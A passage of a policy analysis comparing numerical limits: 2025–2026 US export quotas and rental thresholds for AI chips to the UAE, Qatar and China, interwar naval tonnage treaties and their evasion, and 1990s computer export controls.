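- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and a second Emirati AI company, Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS set no chip quota for any of the listed firms. G42 no longer needed its approval for 35,000 GB300s, which was less than eight months old. Other firms can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Validated status under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had required approval from four departments.

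The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS explained that the two would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become American companies by then. G42 has a plan to become one, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Hindustan Times (2026) reprinted, but the rule does not define what that involves. Moving the headquarters would be easier than changing the owners, who in 2025 included Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the ruling family. The deadline also gives G42 a reason to order as many chips as it can before the exemption expires, since BIS did not cap the quantity.

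BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally, citing its role in the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury) and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The UAE had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's (2026) summary of the *Journal*'s reporting. BIS also called the UAE a regional leader in export controls, but reported no inspection or audit to show that the risk of diversion had fallen since November. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return.

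Democrats in Congress suspected a private motive. BIS had also said that it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to pay for a $2 billion investment, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. A fund belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, had also bought 49% of the company that issued the currency. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that the talks had not involved the Trump family. Whatever the motive, the episode shows that a negotiated limit does little to bind the government that grants it, since BIS could lift the UAE's limit without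 showing that the danger it addressed had passed.

### Qatar's quota

In mid-November 2026, Hancock reported that Gulf governments feared the turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned, would make Washington slower to approve chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) announced the largest Gulf quota it had published. It agreed to authorise up to 300,000 "advanced chips" for Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar.

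Soon afterwards Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds this figure to Qatar's, but the Israeli figure is a company's plan, while the Qatari one is a government's limit. The table groups the Gulf figures by who published them.

| Date | Buyer | Quantity | Unit | Who gave the figure |
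|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | G42 | 100,000 a year, at least to 2027 | "most advanced" chips | Unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | US firms in the UAE | 400,000 a year, at least to 2027 | "most advanced" chips | Unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | G42 | 35,000 | GB300 equivalents | Commerce Department |
| November 2025 | Humain | 35,000 | GB300 equivalents | Commerce Department |
| November 2026 | QAI | 100,000 through 2028 | "advanced chips" | Commerce Department |
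| November 2026 | US-run data centres in Qatar | 200,000 through 2028 | "advanced chips" | Commerce Department |

### A number of chips and a quantity of compute

The Commerce Department did not define "advanced chips" in its Qatari announcement, and it dropped the reference to a particular model that it had made a year earlier. Qatar's computing power therefore depends on which chips it buys. The next table uses each chip's TPP, with CSIS's rough projection for the generation due in 2027.

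| If all 300,000 chips were | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 2025 country allocation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 300,000 | 6 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | about 760,000 | 15 |
| GB300 | about 1.1 million | 23 |
| 2027 generation | about 2.3 million | 47 |

Under a quota counted in chips, a buyer that waits until 2028 gets more computing power from the same allowance, because newer chips are more powerful. The department may have expected newer hardware, since it valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", or at least $67,000 a chip. That is more than twice the Reuters figure for Blackwells in 2025, though it may also include servers and networking.

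The November 2025 allowances avoid most of this growth because they are counted in GB300 equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Counting this way requires a conversion rate, which the Commerce Department did not publish. A GB300 equals 3.8 H100s by TPP but only 2.5 by 16-bit performance. A company that filled its allowance with H100s could buy about 133,000 by the first measure and 88,000 by the second.

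Qatar's quota also counts chips delivered, as did the UAE's, according to press reports. If a Qatari data centre scraps old chips in 2028, the announcement includes no extra allowance for replacing them.

### Which chips count as American

The split between local and American operators is an aggregation rule that determines whose total each chip counts toward. It is meant to leave most of the compute with companies that American law can reach. The reported UAE framework reserved 80% for American firms, and Qatar's quota reserves two thirds.

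Under the Diffusion Rule, both the owner and the operator of a validated site's chips needed approval, but the Qatari announcement mentions only the operator. An American cloud company could run a data centre whose chips belonged to a Qatari investor, or rent most of the data centre's capacity to QAI, and the chips would apparently still count towards the American 200,000. Private terms may forbid this. G42's planned change of nationality raises a similar problem, because if the company became American, its chips would move from the local share to the American one without leaving Abu Dhabi.

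### Published checks

The governments have published little about how anyone will check these limits. In 2025 the Commerce Department referred to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain, and in 2026 to rules for Qatar on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks. In each case it said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not announce how often the companies must report, whether inspectors may count the chips, or what happens after a breach. Publishing some of these details could help smugglers, but publishing the penalties is unlikely to. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, had already asked for "verifiable guardrails" on the UAE deal.

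The most detailed public commitment is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding agreement between Microsoft and G42 to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, export controls and customer checks. The companies signed it after consulting the American and Emirati governments. Despite its name, no government is a party to it, according to Microsoft.

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but since July 2026 the largest buyers there have not needed licences, so BIS can no longer count their chips from its own records. BIS estimated that the change would save about 50 applications a year, a small benefit compared with losing its view of most of the country's supply. The rule does not require the exempt firms to report how many chips they receive. BIS was more careful in November 2026, when it extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and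 Thailand. It exempted American-headquartered buyers there too, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS required exporters to report those sales.

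## The US limits of 2026 on computing for China

While the Commerce Department was settling quotas with Gulf governments, BIS issued two numerical limits on China's access to American AI chips. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered sales of certain older chips to China, but only up to half the quantity that American customers have received. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside China have needed a licence to rent Chinese companies more than a fixed amount of computing power. Officials could use either kind of limit to set a ceiling for a partner country.

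### Half of what American customers receive

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume it would refuse licences to ship its most tightly controlled chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with larger, faster memory, so its TPP is the same, about 15,800. The MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well over the limits.

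The bandwidth test partly makes up for the absence of memory speed from the TPP formula. But BIS uses bandwidth only to decide which chips are eligible. Once a chip has qualified, only its TPP counts towards the limit. The exporter has to show that

TPP sent to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

Both totals cover a single product, from the day it first shipped to American customers until the exporter applies for a licence. Chips count toward the American total only if the customer will use them in the United States, so H200s that an American company installs in Norway don't raise China's limit.

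Suppose American customers have received a million H200s, totaling 15,824 million TPP, when an exporter first applies. Half of that is 7,912 million TPP, or 500,000 H200s, which is ten times the country allocation in the Diffusion Rule. The table continues this invented example as American customers buy a final 200,000 H200s and then switch to newer chips.

| Application | H200s shipped to US customers so far | Limit for China | Already sent to China | Room left |
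|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| A year later | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Two years later | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

The limit never falls, even if American customers scrap their H200s, because BIS counts everything shipped since launch. But the limit is a ratio to sales of one ageing product, so it will stop rising once those customers stop buying H200s.

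BIS applies the ratio to each product separately. If American customers had bought 100,000 MI325Xs, China could receive 50,000 MI325Xs in addition to its H200s, and Nvidia could not use AMD's share. BIS therefore does not have to compare different chips, since every unit of a product has the same TPP. A chip designed only for the Chinese market has a limit of zero, because American customers have never bought it. A slowed-down H200 would presumably count as a separate product and also have a limit of zero, since BIS identifies a product by its speed, memory, connections and power use.

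BIS said it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ratio is only loosely connected to that aim because it leaves out all of Huawei's chips and the Blackwell chips that American companies have been buying instead of H200s.

A separate condition could prove stricter. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so while American buyers are waiting for Blackwells, an exporter might struggle to certify this for newly made H200s, though not for those already in its warehouse.

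### Who supplies the figures

With each application, the exporter gives BIS the number of chips shipped to commercial customers in the United States, the chips' specifications, and evidence that sales to China stay within the 50% limit. BIS said that it would routinely confirm the accuracy of these certifications, using any methods it thought appropriate. A distributor that wanted to export H200s would need Nvidia's sales figures to calculate the ratio. BIS did not explain what would happen if two exporters applied at once and both relied on the same unused part of the limit.

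Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the exporter stated. It can test a representative sample that it picks itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, run the tests there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. These tests would probably catch a shipment of Blackwell chips labelled as H200s. They would not catch an exporter that overstated its American sales, or a customer that bought H200s for a data centre in Texas and later sent them abroad.

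BIS did not provide for a public tally of sales to China, although it had done so for each capped country under the Diffusion Rule. The rule therefore gives outsiders no way to work out how many chips exporters have sold under it, or how much of the 50% limit remains. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but one application can cover any number of chips.

Further conditions apply when Chinese buyers rent out their chips. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. It must also verify that nobody will pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users the licence does not list, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, the second condition would stop a Chinese developer that rented the chips from publishing the weights of a model trained on them.

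BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese cloud company could apply for H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, but would expect a refusal for the same chips in Singapore. Until November, it could instead rent chips in Singapore from someone else.

### The threshold for renting

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia or Singapore could therefore rent Chinese companies access to chips that could not legally be shipped to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, of selling such access, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on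 remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that closed this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gets round the old advice by attaching the new requirement to the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

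Under the rule, a significant volume is more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, 300 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, or 200 GB300s. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. Licensing starts at this threshold, whereas the 50% ratio is a ceiling. BIS decides applications above the threshold case by case and has set no upper limit, so it could in principle license a Chinese company to rent 100,000 chips.

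BIS's reasons were mainly military. It argued that computing power on this scale can train or run advanced models, which could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The argument is stronger for running models than for training them. At their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have restricted training abroad. In 2025, BIS had described 1,700 H100s as well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. Another advantage of a low threshold is that a Chinese developer trying to stay under it has to find many more data centres.

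Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, which BIS issued without consulting them first. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider challenging the threshold and the method of adding up sites. A cloud company could fairly object that 12 million TPP is a tiny part of a modern data centre's computing power and equals fewer chips with each generation. CSIS projects that fewer than 100 of the chips due in 2027 would reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster also says BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are open to challenge, which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 advice.

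Nvidia began limiting these rentals before BIS did. A week before the announcement, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company was holding its overseas cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota. If that quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's terms, but only about 760 without a licence from BIS. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

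BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it did not consider them the same security threat. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough to power about 450,000 H100s, or nearly 600 times the threshold. How much of that capacity requires a licence will depend on how much of it is used to rank TikTok videos, and the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model within a day.

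### Linked sites and parent companies

The 12 million TPP threshold applies to one data centre or to the combined total of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three sites in Malaysia, each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, which is under the threshold. If the sites are linked, they supply 14.2 million TPP together and the operator needs a licence.

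Large cloud companies often link their sites in this way so that customers can move work between them, and these companies may have to count many sites as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The test counts the chips in connected data centres rather than all the chips a customer rents. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, 14,000 in total, without any operator needing a licence. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption was stricter, because BIS added up everything one parent company bought. The developer would find it hard to train a single model on such scattered chips but could easily use them to serve a finished model, since each group can run its own copy.

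It is less clear how BIS would count several small customers of one data centre. In its explanation, BIS refers to supplying "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others. Ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would use 15.8 million TPP in total, which is over the threshold if BIS counts them together, but each company would be far below it if BIS counts them separately.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. BIS applies the same test to Macau and to the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It already used this test for buyers, and in June 2026 it confirmed that selling chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States still required a licence, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*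 (2026) explains. The November rule extended the test to companies that rent chips. It also covers indirect access, so a Singaporean firm needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips and let a company in Beijing use them.

Finding a company's ultimate parent can be difficult. In reports on the November rule, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) calls Megaspeed a Singapore company, while *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it a Chinese one. BIS expects data centres and exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership, but a small operator has fewer means to do so than a government.

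### Changes after delivery

Unlike a delivery quota, the November rule also covers how chips are used after they arrive. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers, and two years later starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The owner or operator would then need a licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. BIS also closed off an exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, so installing the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement.

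This design makes sense for computing power that people can easily redirect, but BIS will often have to learn about the change from the operator. Customs records won't show that a data centre has taken on a new customer, because nothing crosses a border.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. The comment period closes four weeks before the deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. They must also have the licence by the deadline, so they depend on how fast BIS processes applications.

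### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is American. BIS cited a higher than normal risk of diversion. It set no ceiling for any of the five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

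The exclusion for American buyers covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and, according to Stan, depends on monthly reports to BIS. Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia, which might have broken the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, would now face no numerical limit and need no licence for its chips. A Japanese company building in Malaysia would need a licence, although the Diffusion Rule had treated Japan as one of the closest allies. The exclusion does not appear to cover rentals, so Oracle would still need permission to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP from its Malaysian data centre.

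In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, removing the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It kept the exemption for chips that companies hold while manufacturing them, and it kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Without that authority, BIS would have trouble applying the new limits to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to Malaysia.

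Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries no longer have a numerical limit to plan around, and their treatment depends partly on how they enforce the new rule. BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing under the US export rules.

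## Warship tonnage limits, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 bound the countries that wrote it, unlike the American limits on chips. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, all victors in the First World War, each agreed to limit the total weight of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). A new arms race was starting. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the Americans were talking about surpassing the British fleet, Japan wanted eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and Britain, which would once have outbuilt them both, was nearly bankrupt after the war.

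### National totals and limits per ship

The treaty, reproduced in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name every capital ship each power could keep. It also sets the ceilings that the fleets were to reach as new ships replaced old ones.

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling in tons | Ratio | Ships of maximum size under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
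| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 | 9 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 1.67 | 5 |

Many accounts, including the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), put the French and Italian shares at 1.75, but the tonnages give 1.67. Japan wanted 70% of the American total, which its navy thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. It settled for 60% in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region.

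Agreeing on which ships counted as already built took some bargaining too. The first American proposal would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for and that had entered service a few weeks earlier. Japan kept the ship, and in exchange the United States finished two nearly complete battleships and Britain was allowed to build two new ones. Even after scrapping four older ships to make room, Britain would have 558,950 tons, 6% over its ceiling, until replacement began in the 1930s.

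No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had their own national totals (135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan) and a normal limit of 27,000 tons per ship.

A power could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and could start building the replacement after 17, but with a few exceptions nobody could start one before November 1931. Once the new ship was complete, the owner had six months to make the old one unfit for war and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but most could not change its side armour or main guns. The negotiators had not listed every kind of improvement, and as gun ranges grew, navies wanted to tilt their old guns higher. The Americans at first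 thought the treaty forbade this, but they later accepted the British view that it did not.

The British Empire was a single party, so a cruiser that Australia bought would later count toward the British total. No party could sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, or build a country outside the treaty a warship that exceeded the size limits.

### Standard displacement

*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that delegates chose tonnage as the unit because it was simple and because a ship's guns, armour and speed were usually related to its weight. Tonnage thus served as a measure of a warship's capability, roughly as TPP does for a chip. But a ship's weight changes whenever it takes on fuel or stores, so the parties had to agree on how much of each to include when counting its tonnage.

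Warships were measured by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its full crew, ammunition, food, drinking water and war stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. This was a compromise. The obvious alternative was to weigh every ship with some fixed share of its fuel and supplies, but the Americans objected that their ships needed long range to cross the Pacific. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian ship of the same tonnage that never left the Mediterranean.

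No ship went to sea at its standard weight, which excluded fuel. The American cruiser *Pensacola* weighed 9,100 tons by that measure and about 11,500 fully loaded, so roughly a fifth of its loaded weight did not count. Longer range still used up some of the American tonnage limit, because the larger hull needed to hold the fuel did count.

Parts of the definition were vague. In January 1931, nine years after the treaty was signed, a member of the British Parliament asked the Admiralty how other navies were applying it. The replies (Hansard, 1931) show that the British allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, but the Admiralty did not know what other navies allowed, or how much food, water and ammunition they counted. The amounts were fairly small, though. Carrying 50 fewer shells for each gun would save a cruiser with ten 8-inch guns about 56 tons, or half a percent of a 10,000-ton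 ship.

Designers found bigger reductions in counted tonnage. According to Naval Gazing, navies left the liquid-filled compartments that protected a hull against torpedoes empty most of the time so that the liquid would not count. The Americans went further with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, carriers they were converting from unfinished battlecruisers. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for such a conversion, but each ship displaced 36,000. The navy argued that the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships covered the difference, and it listed them at 33,000.

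### Cruisers

The Washington conference set no national totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and the British then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers they would need to hunt them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a limit per ship instead. Any warship other than a capital ship or carrier could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a country could build as many as it liked.

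Before this, a typical cruiser had weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones had usually carried 6-inch guns. Afterwards, the largest permitted cruiser became the normal one. Japan began building four, the British naval staff recommended seventeen, and the US Congress authorised eight in 1924 and fifteen more in 1929. According to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller allowance of battleships. The naval historian Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of cruisers (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

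The treaty was only part of the reason navies built large cruisers. In 1920, a year before the conference, American officers had asked for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons because they admired a British design of 9,750 tons. They wanted range for the Pacific, and would probably have kept asking for large cruisers without a treaty. But once battleship building stopped, cruisers took on work that battleships might have done, and a navy that built a smaller cruiser gave up weight that its rivals would use.

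Britain, the United States and Japan tried to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The Americans wanted large ships with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted many small ones to guard their trade routes. Neither would accept the other's preferred way of counting ships.

In 1929 the American diplomat Hugh Gibson suggested a "yardstick", a formula that would convert cruisers into a common value using their tonnage, gun calibre and perhaps speed. The suggestion restarted the talks, although the American admiral who worked with Gibson privately called it "a mess". Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, thought one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones, but he also wrote that large cruisers were worth "almost an infinity of smaller craft". The negotiators never agreed on the formula or used it.

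### The London treaty of 1930

The three governments capped cruisers anyway, by splitting them into two classes with separate totals. Heavy cruisers had guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers had smaller ones. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives these ceilings, in tons, for the end of 1936:

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
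|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The 1930 London Naval Treaty gave Japan the 70% ratio it had been refused in 1922, though not in heavy cruisers. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and removed nine more capital ships from service. That left 15 American, 15 British and 9 Japanese capital ships, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3.

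One clause did contain an exchange rate. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that the United States chose not to build, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. A heavy cruiser weighed about 10,000 tons, so this valued a ton of heavy cruiser at about one and a half tons of light. The odd figure has a simple explanation. If the United States gave up all three, its cruisers would come to

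150,000 + 143,500 + (3 × 15,166) = 338,998 tons

and the British total was 339,000. The negotiators seem to have started from equality with Britain and worked back to the rate, without settling what a heavy cruiser was worth in battle.

The parties could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the receiving class's total. Ships of 600 tons or less did not count, nor did slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons that had no torpedoes. France and Italy stayed out of these totals, so the other three included an escape clause. Any of the three could exceed its ceiling if new warships built by a country outside the limits threatened its security, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

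### Compliance without inspectors

Both treaties relied on the parties' declarations. Neither gave anyone the right to inspect a ship, a right that Soviet and American negotiators would arrange for missiles decades later. Under the Washington treaty, a power replacing a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others when it started and finished the new one, and give its standard displacement, length, beam and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The London treaty extended this requirement to most smaller warships, with reports due within a month of starting and of finishing each one.

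The dimensions provided a check. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so a foreign officer who knew the size of the hull could estimate the ship's weight from how deep it sat. But he could not see how much fuel was on board. Fuel and boiler water weighed about 2,400 tons on the *Pensacola*, more than the excess weight of any of the cruisers below.

| Ships | Limit in tons | Actual standard displacement | Excess |
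|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, *Myōkō* class | 10,000 | about 11,600 | 16% |
| Japan, *Takao* class | 10,000 | about 11,350 | 14% |
| Japan, *Mogami* class | 10,000 (Japan reported 8,500) | about 11,000 | 10% |
| Italy, *Zara* class | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | 13% to 17% |
| United States, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

The false weights reported for the *Mogami* class distorted the count the most. Each country had a limit on its total light cruiser tonnage, so understating a ship's weight left room for more ships. Reporting four cruisers as 2,500 tons lighter than they were would hide 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's limit for light cruisers, though Japan did not finish the last of the four until 1937. From 1939 it also replaced their 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which made them heavy cruisers.

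Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30% excess tonnage by reporting a false draught, but that anything larger would be obvious. The declarations, backed by ordinary naval intelligence, were good enough to stop a country from secretly building an extra battleship. Fanning finds that enforcement became much harder after 1930, when navies had to track several classes of smaller ships. By 1933, American and British delegates suspected Japan of violations and discussed a plan for checking compliance, but they dropped it because they could not agree on how to punish a violator.

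### The end of the treaties

The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it after that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, then demanded a ceiling equal to those of Britain and the United States. When they refused, it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Both treaties' tonnage limits ended that December.

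Many Japanese officers had resented the 60% ratio from the start. Costlow writes that on the day Japan accepted it, the naval officer Katō Kanji shouted in tears that war with America had begun. By 1929 Katō was chief of the naval staff, and he approved a report recommending that Japan abandon the Washington limits. Fanning adds other causes, including the Depression, Japan's expansion in China, and the growing importance of aircraft carriers, which the diplomats of 1930 had almost ignored.

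Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty in March 1936 that set no limits on each country's total tonnage. According to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, it kept the limit of 35,000 tons for a capital ship and lowered the limit on its guns to 14 inches, with an exception if any of the Washington powers stayed out. Britain renounced what remained of the treaty in September 1939.

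### Whether the limits worked

Costlow argues that the Washington treaty mostly confirmed what governments had already decided. Britain was planning on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, Congress wanted to save money, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately admitted that Japan could not afford its planned fleet. Much of this is persuasive, but Costlow also quotes the Japanese navy's advice to Katō during the talks that if the conference failed, a competition "far keener than at present" would follow. Each government may have wanted to stop building but been unwilling to stop alone, in which case the treaty did change what they built. The long pause in battleship building is hard to explain otherwise, and within a year of the limits expiring Japan began the *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the old maximum.

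Costlow's more serious charge, taken from the historian John Maurer, is that the treaties left Britain and the United States too weak to deter Japan in 1941. But the United States could have built far more than it did without breaking the treaties. Krepon (2012) quotes Henry Stimson, who negotiated the London treaty and later blamed Congress and the president for the lack of ships, and notes that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Still, the hope of further treaties had some effect on Congress. Fanning reports that between 1922 and the cruiser bill of the late 1920s, the House added to every such bill a clause inviting the president to call another disarmament conference.

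Other writers judge the treaties by narrower aims and rate them more highly. Christopher Hall, in his history of the treaties, credits them with controlling competition in the strategic weapons of the day. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from John Jordan's study of the five fleets, and rejects the view that the Second World War proves the Washington treaty failed. Their case is stronger than the critics' on capital ships but weaker on cruisers, at least until 1930.

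Japan probably had the least reason to complain, since the treaty gave it 60% of America's battleship tonnage although its economy was about 18% as large, by Naval Gazing's figures. Katō Tomosaburō saw the advantage of holding a richer rival to a fixed ratio, but the officers who prevailed after him considered the ratio an insult, and the treaty depended on their continued consent.

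## US limits on computer exports, 1990s to 2006

In the 1990s, the United States sorted countries into tiers and set a maximum speed for the computers that companies could sell to each tier without a licence. It did not limit the number sold, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of cruisers but not how many each navy could build. Officials wanted to keep the fastest machines from governments that might use them to simulate nuclear explosions or design submarines.

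### Theoretical operations per second

From 1991, the Commerce Department rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To calculate it, an engineer worked out each processor's peak rate, including operations on short numbers, and combined the rates with a fixed formula. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), such a rating has to be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit.

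CTP had the same strengths as today's measure, total processing performance (TPP), and similar weaknesses. It ignored the time a processor spent fetching data from memory. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

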